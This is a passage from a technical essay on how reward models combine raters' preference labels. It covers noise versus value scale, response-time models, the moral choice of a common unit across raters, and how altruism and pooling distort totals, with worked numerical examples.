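If model 2 fits much worse than model 1, the groups have different tradeoffs and the test ends. Otherwise, the researcher compares models 2 and 3 to see whether the scales differ. The test statistic is twice the difference between the models' log-likelihoods, which measure how probable the observed choices are under each model. With two attributes, a statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

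Suppose Hugo and Iris each judge pairs that differ by one point of depth and pairs that differ by one point of plain language. If each rater gives 400 answers for each kind of pair, in exactly the expected proportions, the first statistic is about 10, and the researcher correctly concludes that their tradeoffs differ. With 100 answers instead of 400, the statistic is only about 2.6, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that they differ only in scale. Iris's choices are so close to chance that a small sample gives only a rough estimate of her tradeoff.

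Jonas has Hugo's private weights and Iris's β, so his fitted weights are (0.5, 0.25). When the researcher compares him with Hugo, the first statistic is 0 and the second is about 25, even with 100 answers of each kind. The test correctly finds the same tradeoff and a different scale. But "equal weights" in this test only means proportional weights, so the result doesn't show that Jonas cares as much as Hugo. Carla's concern for like-minded experts would also appear as a difference in scale, since it multiplies both of her weights by 1.5.

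More elaborate models estimate such differences across many people at once. Latent class models sort respondents into groups with similar weights, but *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff* warns that ordinary versions can confound differences in preferences with differences in the amount of error. It uses a version that estimates both preference groups and error groups. Such a model can separate differences in tradeoffs from differences in scale, but it still can't show whether a small scale means weak values or noisy choices.

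### Ratios, shares and payments

Ratios remove β if it is the same for every attribute, but their average depends on which attribute is the denominator. The ratio of depth to plain language is 2 for Hugo and 0.5 for Iris. The average is 1.25, so depth seems to matter more. But the ratio of plain language to depth also averages 1.25, so by that measure plain language seems to matter more.

Shares avoid this problem. *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, a study in eight European countries, calculates them by dividing the weight on each attribute's best level by the sum of those weights. Hugo's shares are 2/3 and 1/3 and Iris's are 1/3 and 2/3, so their average correctly gives the two attributes equal weight. But using shares, like using the weights in *The Missing Coefficients*, requires assuming that everyone's private weights have the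 same total. This is true of Hugo and Iris, whose private weights total 3 each.

A fee on each response provides a unit outside the attributes. The developer can divide a rater's fitted weights by her fitted weight on a dollar, which again removes β. *Regional differences in farmers' preferences for a native bee conservation policy* allows a check of how well this works, because it fitted several models to the same choices by farmers in Thailand, with costs in baht. Allowing scale to vary between farmers raised the average weights on the five non-cost attributes by 14% to 39%, but these averages changed by only 1% to 12% when divided by the average cost weight. For example, the raw weight on an increase in native bees rose by 28%, while its value moved from about 730 baht to 721.

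The payment remedy assumes that money matters equally to everyone. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.5 points to Hugo but 1 point to Iris, who has less money. Hugo would pay $4 for a point of depth and $2 for a point of plain language, while Iris would pay $1 and $2. The totals are $5 for depth and $4 for plain language, so depth appears more valuable. Iris now has less influence because she has less money, rather than because her choices are less consistent.

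### Repeated questions and shared items

Under the Bradley–Terry model, asking a rater the same question twice does not separate β from the rater's values, because the rate of repeated answers depends on the same product of the two as the original choices. When one response is a point deeper and otherwise identical, Hugo picks it 88% of the time, so he gives the same answer twice 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). Iris picks it 56% of the time and repeats her answer 51% of the time. A rater with private weights of (0.25, 0.5) and β = 1 would repeat her answer just as often as Iris.

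Repeated questions are more useful for finding out why a rater looks inconsistent. If Iris gave the same answer 95% of the time, the developer should look for a missing attribute such as tone, although Iris might also be remembering her first answer. Repeated questions can also show how β changes for one person. If a rater's fitted weights all halve when she is tired, the developer can infer that her β has halved, assuming that her values haven't changed.

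To compare different people, a developer could give everyone the same anchor item, a pair whose difference in value the developer assumes is equal for all of them. Suppose one answer contains a factual error and the developer assumes that avoiding it is worth 2 points to everyone. Hugo picks the correct answer 88% of the time, which implies β = 1. Iris picks it 62% of the time, which implies β = 0.25 under the same assumption. Dividing her fitted weights by 0.25 gives her private weights, (1, 2).

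If avoiding the error is worth only 1 point to Iris, she picks the correct answer 56% of the time. The developer then estimates β as 0.125 and her private weights as (2, 4), twice their real size. Using anchors across languages requires the same assumption, because an error may be harder to notice or more serious in one language than in the other. The developer can't test this assumption with the comparisons, which determine only β times the anchor's value.

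### Asking raters how strong a preference is

Developers can also ask raters whether an answer is slightly or clearly better, but people may use these words differently. *ResponseRank* reduces this problem by comparing strength only within a rater. It ranks each rater's comparisons from strongest to weakest and fits a reward model whose score differences follow the same order. This only requires that a rater use "clearly" for stronger preferences than "slightly".

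The researchers tested this by training reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences from 227 crowdworkers, and scoring them on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Using stated strength improved the score by 0.6 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.414). Using agreement among the four people who rated each pair improved it by 3.0 points, and a model trained this way matched the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer pairs.

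Agreement may predict well, but it doesn't measure how much people care, since people will often agree when they share a mild preference and will disagree when they have intense but opposing ones.

The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, described earlier, give a rough estimate of how large a difference raters mean by "much better" and "slightly better". If each judgement were an independent Bradley–Terry choice with the same probability for every pair in its category, the repeat rates would imply log-odds differences of about 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better", so "much better" would mean about twice as large a difference. However, the sample was very small.

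### What response time reveals

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Psychologists have found this even when people judge which of two numbers is larger, and other studies have found it in risky choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show how to use this pattern to learn preferences without assuming a particular form of noise.

Without an assumption about noise, a rater who chooses an option most of the time may not value it more on average. Suppose x seems 1 point better than y to a rater on 70% of occasions, and y seems 4 points better on the other 30%. She picks x 70% of the time, but on average y seems 0.5 points better (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5). The Bradley–Terry model rules this out by assuming that the noise is symmetric.

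Response times would give this rater away, because her choices of y come from large differences and should be quick. If she picks x with probability p, above one half, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that she values x at least as much as y when

F_y(t) ≤ [p/(1−p)] × F_x(t) for every time t

Here F_x(t) is the share of her choices of x that take no longer than t, and F_y(t) is the same for y. For any time limit, she must have picked x within it at least as often as y. Suppose 30% of her choices of x and 80% of her choices of y take less than two seconds. Quick choices of x then make up 21% of all her choices and quick choices of y make up 24%, so the condition fails and the researcher can't draw a conclusion.

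The proof assumes that larger differences lead to faster choices, but the researcher doesn't need to know how many seconds correspond to a point. If x leads at every time limit, then for any number of points z, x seems better by more than z at least as often as y does. Adding up the gap between these two frequencies over all values of z gives the average difference, which therefore can't favour y.

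With symmetric noise, response times can also show how a rater ranks two options she never compared. Suppose she picks z over x 80% of the time and z over y 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, z's lead over x must be larger than its lead over y, so she values y more than x. But this inference assumes the noise is the same in both pairs.

Let m be the average difference between z and x. Because the noise is symmetric, a difference above 2m is as likely as one below 0, which happens on 20% of occasions. These large differences account for a quarter of her choices of z (20/80), and they are the fastest quarter. The cut-off time for that quarter is therefore how long she takes when the difference is exactly 2m. For z and y, the corresponding cut-off is for the fastest two thirds (40/60). If the cut-off times are 3 seconds for x and 2 seconds for y, z's lead over y is larger, so she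 values x more than y after all.

This comparison assumes that a given difference in value always takes her the same time to judge. Comparing Hugo's preferences with Iris's in the same way would also require assuming that it takes both of them the same time.

### Response time in reward learning

Most uses of response time in reward learning assume a more specific process, the drift-diffusion model. In this model, the rater gathers noisy evidence that drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the difference in value, d. She decides when the evidence reaches a threshold a on either side, and a higher threshold means she is more cautious. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, and her average decision time is (a/d) × tanh(ad), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 for positive inputs.

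*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) shows that choices alone recover 2ad, while choices and times together recover d/a. To get the second quantity, the researcher scores each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average score by the average decision time. Multiplying the two quantities gives 2d², so the threshold cancels. Suppose Hugo judges a point of depth and Iris a point of plain language, each worth 2 points to the person judging:

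| | Threshold a | From choices, 2ad | From choices and times, d/a | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Iris | 0.125 | 0.5 | 16 | 2 |

If the unit of time is a minute, Hugo takes about 11 seconds on average and Iris takes just under one second. The developer can now attribute Iris's small fitted weights to haste.

But the model fixes the noise in the evidence at the same level for every rater. If Iris's evidence were twice as noisy, a difference of 4 points and a threshold of 0.25 would produce the same choices and decision times. Without the assumption of equal noise, response times can't separate value from caution.

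Even for a single rater, response time helps most when preferences are strong. With β = 1, a rater picks the better option 98.2% of the time if the difference is 4 points and 99.3% of the time if it is 5, so a developer would need many choices to distinguish the two cases. The average decision time, however, is about 18% shorter in the 5-point case. The 2024 study fitted the model to participants' data from three real datasets and then simulated new choices. Adding decision times consistently reduced errors in finding each simulated person's best option.

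Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that error grows exponentially with the size of the true weights when learning from choices alone, but only polynomially when response times are added. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, their method had significantly lower error than training on choices alone. But they simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test doesn't show how well real response times would work. The method also assumes that everyone shares one reward function, and if the drift-diffusion threshold is unknown, it recovers only the reward divided by that threshold.

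Real response times have been less helpful. In simulations, *ResponseRank* matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data, but it performed poorly on MultiPref when it used the crowdworkers' actual response times. The paper suggests that this may be because the workers also had to rate strength, score several qualities and justify their choices, all of which added to the recorded time.

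Response times also include the time people spend taking in the options. Ignoring this time made little difference in the 2024 simulations, but Sawarni and colleagues note that it may depend on the text in language tasks. If a rater reads for 40 seconds and decides in two, the extra time needed to read a longer answer can be mistaken for a weaker preference. According to the 2024 study, crowdworkers' attention also varies, which makes their response times less reliable.

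Two papers from May 2026 use response times to learn from raters with different values. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on such raters may not rank options by their average utility, and proposes using response times to supply the missing information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that labels alone aren't always enough to adapt a reward model to a new kind of rater, and that adding response times solves this problem under the drift-diffusion model.

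The second paper fixes the threshold at ½ for everyone. This is correct for Hugo but four times too high for Iris, so the ratio of her choices to her response times would imply a difference of 8 points instead of 2. Her haste gives her too little weight when only choices are used, and too much when response times are used with the wrong threshold.

### Choosing a common unit

Even the private weights in these examples depend on a choice of unit. If Iris's weights were (2, 4) and her β were 0.125, she would make the same choices. Her response times could also stay the same if her threshold were higher and her evidence noisier. To say that her weights are (1, 2) and Hugo's are (2, 1), someone has to decide how a point of her welfare compares with a point of his.

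Knowing the noise exactly wouldn't be enough to separate values from scale. A language model's temperature sets how random its choices are, but in Buchanan and Foster's experiments, those choices still depended only on the ratio of the utility's scale to the temperature. The researchers therefore had to assume that the utility's scale was constant across prompts.

Each remedy fixes the unit in its own way. The table applies four of them to the same two people, using the earlier assumptions that a dollar matters twice as much to Iris as to Hugo and that avoiding the factual error is worth half as much to her:

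| What counts as equal between raters | Hugo | Iris | Total | Tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice consistency | (2, 1) | (0.25, 0.5) | (2.25, 1.5) | 1.5 to 1 |
| The sum of each person's weights | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | (1, 1) | 1 to 1 |
| The value of a dollar | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (5, 4) | 1.25 to 1 |
| The value of avoiding the factual error | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.8 to 1 |

A response that is 4 points deeper and 5 points less plain than another is better under the first unit, equally good under the third, and worse under the other two. More data would make each row more precise but wouldn't show which row to use.

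That choice is partly moral. Making everyone's weights add up to the same total gives each person an equal say, which may seem fair, but it gives no extra weight to someone who depends on plain language because of a disability. Using dollars as the unit gives more weight to people who can afford to pay more. A developer who adds up the fitted weights without rescaling them has also chosen a unit, one that favours consistent raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training one reward model on everyone's labels looks like statistical estimation but also decides how to settle disagreements between people.

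Facts about people's lives can still inform the decision. If plain wording determines whether Iris takes her medicine correctly but saves Hugo only a minute of reading, most people would say she has more at stake. A developer could learn both facts by studying what happens to readers, but would still have to judge how many of Hugo's minutes matter as much as one of Iris's missed doses.

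## Combining raters who care about one another

A developer who has settled on a common unit can still get a total wrong if some of the people counted care about others. Suppose an option would raise A's welfare by 3 points, while B and C would each lose 1. Their private gains and losses add up to +1, so a developer who wants the largest total should choose the option.

Now suppose the developer asks each person how good the option is, all things considered, and adds up the answers. If everyone counts each other person's welfare at half their own (λ = 0.5), A reports 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2. B reports −1 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 0, and so does C. The total is +2, so the option still looks good. But suppose A is self-interested, while B and C count each other's welfare as much as their own (λ = 1) and ignore A's. Then A reports 3, B and C each report −2, and the total is −1. The developer now rejects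 the option, although nobody's private gain or loss has changed.

### Why uneven concern distorts a total

A person's gain enters the total once through her own report and again through the report of everyone who cares about her:

total = sum over all people of (private gain) × (1 + the weights others place on that person)

When each of the three people weighs the other two at 0.5, each receives a total weight of 1 from the others, so every gain and loss counts twice. This doubles the total but can't change its sign. When only B and C care about each other, their losses count twice and A's gain counts once. Altruism therefore distorts the total only if some people receive more concern than others.

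Dislike works the same way. If B and C each put a weight of −0.5 on A, her gain disappears from the total altogether.

| Who cares about whom | A reports | B reports | C reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about anyone else | 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Everyone, at 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Only B and C, about each other, at 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| B and C dislike A, at −0.5 | 3 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2 |

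### Counting the benefits but not the costs

Economists encountered this problem in benefit-cost analysis, which adds up what people would pay for a public project and compares the sum with its cost. The altruistic part of these payments can be large. In a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

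Bergstrom (2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, argues that private valuations are the right ones to add if people who care about others respect what those others want. In the working version, Bergstrom (2004) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who live together and could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for its study and Bob $100 for its lounge, and each would pay another $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits total $300 with the altruistic payments and $200 without them.

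If they take the apartment and split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Each is $25 worse off and also regrets the other's loss. The $300 total was wrong because it included Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but left out her regret at his rent. If she counts both, her concern adds half of Bob's net loss to her own, and the total is correctly negative.

In the three-person example, the reports already include everyone's gains and losses, but Bergstrom's argument for private values still applies if the people involved can compensate one another. If A could transfer points like money, she could give B and C 1.2 points each and keep 0.6. B and C would then each be 0.2 points better off privately and, because they care about each other, would each value the result at 0.4. Relying on the altruistic total of −1 would mean rejecting an option that could leave all three better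 off, whether or not they count their concern for one another.

Bergstrom proves this in general. If the private values of a project add up to more than its cost, the cost can be divided so that everyone benefits privately, and therefore also benefits if they care about the others' welfare. But a project can also benefit everyone when its private values add up to less than its cost. A parent who weighs her child's welfare at 1.5 times her own would gladly lose 5 points so that the child could gain 4, although the private total is −1. She would rather give the child 5 points directly, though, so Bergstrom looks at situations where all such gifts have already been made. Under fairly weak technical assumptions, providing more of a public good can then benefit everyone only if the private values of a small increase add up to at least its cost.

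A chatbot's answer doesn't come with compensation, so if the developer chooses the option, A gains and the other two lose. Bergstrom treats a benefit-cost test as a first step, after which someone has to work out who would pay and who would lose. A developer who can't arrange payments needs another reason to add up private values, such as the view that each person's welfare should count exactly once.

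### Survey questions that leave altruism out

Bergstrom credits Johansson with a survey question that prevents the mistake: what would you pay for a project if everyone else had to pay exactly what it was privately worth to them? Bob would then pay $100 for a lounge worth $100 to him, which would leave him neither better nor worse off. Alice's concern for him would therefore add nothing to her answer, and she would say $100. In *Altruism in cost-benefit analysis*, Johansson (1992) derives rules for different kinds of altruism and recommends how surveys should treat it.

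Bergstrom suggests the simpler approach of asking Alice what she would pay for the benefits she would get herself, ignoring any benefits to Bob. This works only if Alice can set aside her concern for Bob, whereas Johansson's question describes a situation in which that concern makes no difference.

A developer could use Johansson's idea without money, for example by telling Carla that the beginners will get an answer written for them whichever response she picks. Her choice then affects only herself, and if she believes the developer, her labels follow her private weights, (2, 0.5). This is easier to arrange for matters of taste than for a response that could hurt someone outside the conversation.

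When a question is vague, people have to decide what to include. One typical survey asked for the most a household would pay for a program to increase the number of whooping cranes by 10%. Bergstrom points out that respondents could read this as a payment only they would make, or as a tax on everyone like them. Strongly altruistic people would probably give a much larger figure under the first reading, but a benefit-cost analysis needs the second. When researchers later asked respondents to another wildlife survey why they would pay, about 40% said they wanted to do their fair share, which is neither a private benefit nor concern for a particular person's welfare.

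### Caring about someone's safety but not their wishes

The case for private values weakens when people care about one part of another person's life more than that person's own preferences would justify. Suppose a safety device is worth $100 to Bob, who doesn't care about Alice's finances. Alice values his safety at half what he does, so the device is worth $50 to her. How much the two of them could pay for it without either being worse off depends on how she feels about his spending:

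| Alice's weight on each dollar Bob spends | Most that Bob could pay | Most that Alice could then pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as her weight on his safety | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 0.2 | $100 | $30 | $130 |
| 0 | $100 | $50 | $150 |

In the top row, Alice respects Bob's tradeoff between safety and money. If he pays all that the device is worth to him, he is no better off, so she won't contribute, and the private value of $100 is the right total. In the other rows, she cares more about keeping him safe than about what he pays for it, so her concern adds value that his own valuation doesn't include. According to Bergstrom, Michael Jones-Lee showed that when concern focuses on safety in this way, the right measure lies between the private and altruistic totals.

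Raters may often care about readers in this way. A rater may want an answer about fasting to include a health warning that most readers would rather skip. If the developer replaces her concern with the readers' own preferences, there is no longer any support for including the warning. Calculations with private weights can't settle whether the warning deserves support, because that is a question about paternalism.

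### Whether concern for others should count

Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, takes the opposite view, arguing that economists should stop assuming that people care only about themselves and should build measures of social welfare from people's actual preferences, including those about how others fare. He quotes a review by Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who ask whether economics isn't committed to respecting people's preferences. On this view, a developer who removes B's concern for C overrules B's judgment about what matters.

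Manski also quotes Marc Fleurbaey, who says that economists and political philosophers usually ignore altruism and jealousy so that what people receive doesn't depend on who is liked or disliked. Manski rejects this convention and treats it as a way to simplify the analysis, but the reason for it is also moral. In the last row of the first table, A's gain counts for nothing because B and C dislike her. Manski accepts that some people want to increase inequality or favour discrimination, and his general framework allows for those preferences too. Anyone who wants to count B's kindness but not her spite needs a further principle to separate them.

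Including social preferences can reverse a decision. In one of Manski's models, a planner offers an extra option to a randomly chosen share φ of the population, and people dislike unequal access. Suppose offering it to everyone would raise average private welfare by 1 point, and unequal access lowers average welfare by 3φ(1 − φ) points. If the planner can reach only half the population, the offer adds 0.5 points of private welfare but unequal access takes away 0.75, so the best policy is to offer it to nobody. If the planner can reach 80%, the gain is 0.8 points and the loss is 0.48, so the best policy is to offer it to all 80%. A planner who counted only private welfare would make the offer in both cases.

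Bergstrom's theorem doesn't refute this, because it assumes that nobody objects to another person's private gain. The disagreement is about what the total is for. If the developer wants to know how well a policy serves each person's life, B's concern for C repeats information C has already provided. If the raters are deciding for their community, one of the roles described earlier, their views about other people are part of the decision.

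Manski also proves that these preferences may not show in a person's choices. If her own choice has a negligible effect on everyone else, and her concern for others doesn't change which of her own options she likes best, she will choose as if she were self-interested, however much she cares about equality. She might choose very differently if she could set the policy for everyone. A rater whose label is one of 100,000 might therefore look selfish if she thinks about its actual effect, and altruistic if she imagines choosing the response that everyone will read. Manski notes that the result conflicts with some real behaviour, such as small donations to large charities. He considers it more promising to ask people about hypothetical choices than to infer such preferences from what they do.

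### Whether altruists lose influence

Adding up all-things-considered reports also gives people who care about others less influence than the people they care about. Suppose A and B are self-interested, but C gives each of their private values a weight of 0.5 alongside her own. An option is worth 4 points to C and −1.5 each to A and B, so the private total is +1. C reports 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, A and B report −1.5 each, and the reported total is −0.5. The option is rejected even though C still wants it after allowing for the harm to A and B, and it would have been accepted if she had reported only her private value of 4.

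One defence of this outcome is that C needs the option less. She is partly satisfied whenever A or B does well, so a group that wants to satisfy its members' preferences can partly satisfy hers by helping the other two. If her stated concern for A and B is sincere, ignoring it would fail to respect her preferences.

The objection to this rule is that a perfectly selfish person has the most to gain from it, because everyone else's reports count his interests while his own counts nobody else's. People who understand the rule also have a reason to hide their concern for others or stop feeling it. A developer can avoid this by adding up only private gains, but that treats C as if she had no view about the others. The objection about incentives applies only if raters know how the developer will use their answers, and many won't. The objection that altruists are worse represented applies even if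 nobody behaves strategically.

C may care only about A's private welfare, or about everything A wants, including what A wants for other people. In the second case, two people's overall satisfaction can each depend on the other's. If each gives the other's overall satisfaction half the weight of their own private welfare, the equations have a solution, in which each weighs the other's private welfare at half their own. If both weights are 1, the equations generally have no solution. Bergstrom cites results showing that, under reasonable conditions, such preferences can be rewritten as preferences over everyone's private welfare, which is the form used here.

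### What a pooled reward model adds up

Most developers put every rater's labels in one dataset and fit a single reward model instead of adding up raters' utilities. This makes the rater's identity hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that the model then ranks options by their Borda count, or how often each would beat the others.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that, if the model can give every response any score, the fitted scores rank the responses by their observed win rates. Fitting adjusts each score until the model's predicted average win rate for that response equals the observed one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

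The ranking therefore depends on which other responses happen to be in the dataset. Suppose three of five raters rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X:

| Response | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer X to Y. If Z weren't in the dataset, X would score highest. Z could be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of Y, and Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many such near-copies. The reward can then depend on how often a model happens to rephrase an answer, even though that frequency has nothing to do with what people want.

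Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the three raters who like X best pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40%, Z's would rise to 50%, and X would win with 60%. Their labels would then reflect strategy as well as taste and altruism.

Many developers reduce each pair to a majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. X wins both of its contests in the example, so it comes first. But a 51% majority counts the same as a unanimous vote, so the dataset contains even less information about how strongly people disagree.

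### A mild majority and a strongly opposed minority

Win rates show what raters prefer but little about how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grant has an average effect of +1.2 points, but if everyone picks the answer that suits them better, answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score those answers lower.

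The paper shows that the Borda count in effect replaces each rater's utility for an option with the share of options she values less. A rater's favourite response can therefore get the same score whether it would change her life or she only slightly prefers it. This may be a fault when a minority has a lot at stake, as here, but the paper warns that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

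Even when choices are noisy, a reward model can favor an option that lowers average welfare. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users value an option at 1 point and the other 30% value it at −M. If M = 10, the average is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. With Bradley–Terry choices and β = 1, the majority picks the option 73% of the time and the minority almost never does. The option still wins 51% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores it above the alternative. Increasing M lowers average welfare without limit but hardly changes the labels, because the minority already rejects the option nearly every time.

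Aouad and colleagues prove how this affects fitted weights when the attribute differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The pooled weights are proportional to an average of all raters' weights in which raters with more predictable choices count for less. The formula implies that the influence of extremely confident raters levels off, although the paper says these raters drop out entirely. A rater whose weights are all ten times as large as another's has about twice the influence on the pooled weights, whereas she would have ten times the influence on the true average.

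Their remedy, the sign estimator, chooses scores that agree with as many individual labels as possible and ignores the size of the score differences. They prove that this ranks options by average utility if people's disagreements are symmetric, meaning that for every rater who values an option more than average by some amount, another values it less by the same amount. In simulations with artificial personas modelled on real users, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the simulations didn't assume symmetry. The method doesn't fix the 70/30 example, where disagreements are far from symmetric, because most labels there favour the option that lowers average welfare.

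### What altruism changes in pooled labels

All of these problems arise among raters who care only about themselves. Altruism can make them better or worse. Suppose A, B and C each compare the option from the start of this section with no change, using β = 1, and the developer pools an equal number of labels from each:

| Who cares about whom | Private total | Total of reports | Option's share of pooled choices |
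|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about anyone else | +1 | +1 | 49.7% |
| Everyone, at 0.5 | +1 | +2 | 62.7% |
| Only B and C, about each other, at 1 | +1 | −1 | 39.7% |

Without altruism, the reward model narrowly rejects the option even though the private total is positive, because A gains a lot but has only one vote in three. When everyone cares about everyone else, B and C take A's gain into account, and the model correctly accepts the option. When only B and C care about each other, the model rejects the option more firmly than it does without altruism.

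Altruism can therefore carry information about how much something matters, which pooling otherwise loses. If the richer students in the Pell Grant example cared about the poorer ones at λ = 0.2 and knew how much the grant was worth to those students, they would value including it at −1 + 0.2 × 10 = 1, and every rater would pick the answer with the grant. A developer who asked only for personal preferences, to keep altruism out of the labels, would get the worse answer. But if raters don't know what the grant is worth to someone who needs it, their altruism can't add that information to the labels.

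Better methods for estimating average utility don't remove altruism either. Suppose every rater gives the audience's utility a weight of λ = 0.5. The sign estimator then estimates the average of θ_rater + 0.5θ_audience. If the raters are a representative sample of the readers and each cares about the average reader, this average is 1.5 times the readers' own average, so the tradeoffs are right. If all the raters have Carla's tastes and all the readers are beginners, the estimator recovers weights in the ratio 2.25 to 1.5, which matches neither group. This error comes from whom the raters care about, and it would remain even if they agreed with each other completely.

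A developer can at least detect that hidden context is present. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. The researchers tested this on human labels from Anthropic, where raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness labels, and 77% with only the harmlessness labels. Training on both sets lowered the figure to 53%, even though the data didn't identify the two kinds of label.

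The ranges can also make a system more cautious. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that scored each response by the low end of its range did so for 13%, with only slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness. But a wide range shows only that something unrecorded affects the labels. It could come from raters with different tastes, or from raters with the same tastes who care about others to different degrees.

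### Labels from a crowd and labels from individuals

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that no method can always rank options by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data, if each label comes from a newly drawn, anonymous rater. Two populations can produce the same labels even though the option with the higher average utility differs between them. Suppose everyone in one population values option X over option Y by 0.4 points, while in the other, 80% value X over Y by 1.1 points and 20% value Y over X by 10 points. With β = 1, X wins 60% of comparisons in both populations. But choosing X over Y raises average utility by 0.4 points in the first and lowers it by about 1.1 points in the second.

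The developer can tell these two populations apart by recording who gave each label and asking everyone the same question twice. If raters don't remember their first answers, people in the first population repeat them 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). In the second population, the 20% who strongly prefer Y nearly always repeat theirs, and the overall rate is 70%. Without names, the developer would see only that 60% of the labels favored X in each round, whichever population gave them.

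Linked labels still don't show how strongly a rater prefers one option to another. A rater who picks Y every time may value it 10 points more than X, or 100. If she values it only 1 point more and chooses ten times as consistently as the others, X is better on average after all. Tracking individuals also takes more work, and Aouad and colleagues report that in their simulations the sign estimator compared favourably with methods that track them.

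When raters care about one another, the developer has another reason to know who gave each report. Suppose she has put everyone's reports in the same unit and knows only that they add up to −1. If everyone cared about everyone else at 0.5, she could divide by 2 to get a private total of −0.5. But if only B and C care about each other, and each gives the other's interests the same weight as their own, dividing by 2 gives the wrong answer. If she knows that A reported 3 and B and C each reported −2, she can tell that B and C reported the same joint loss and count it once, which gives 3 − 2 = +1. To do this, she has to know who cares about whom and how much. She could learn this by asking B and C each to choose between options that affect only the two of them.
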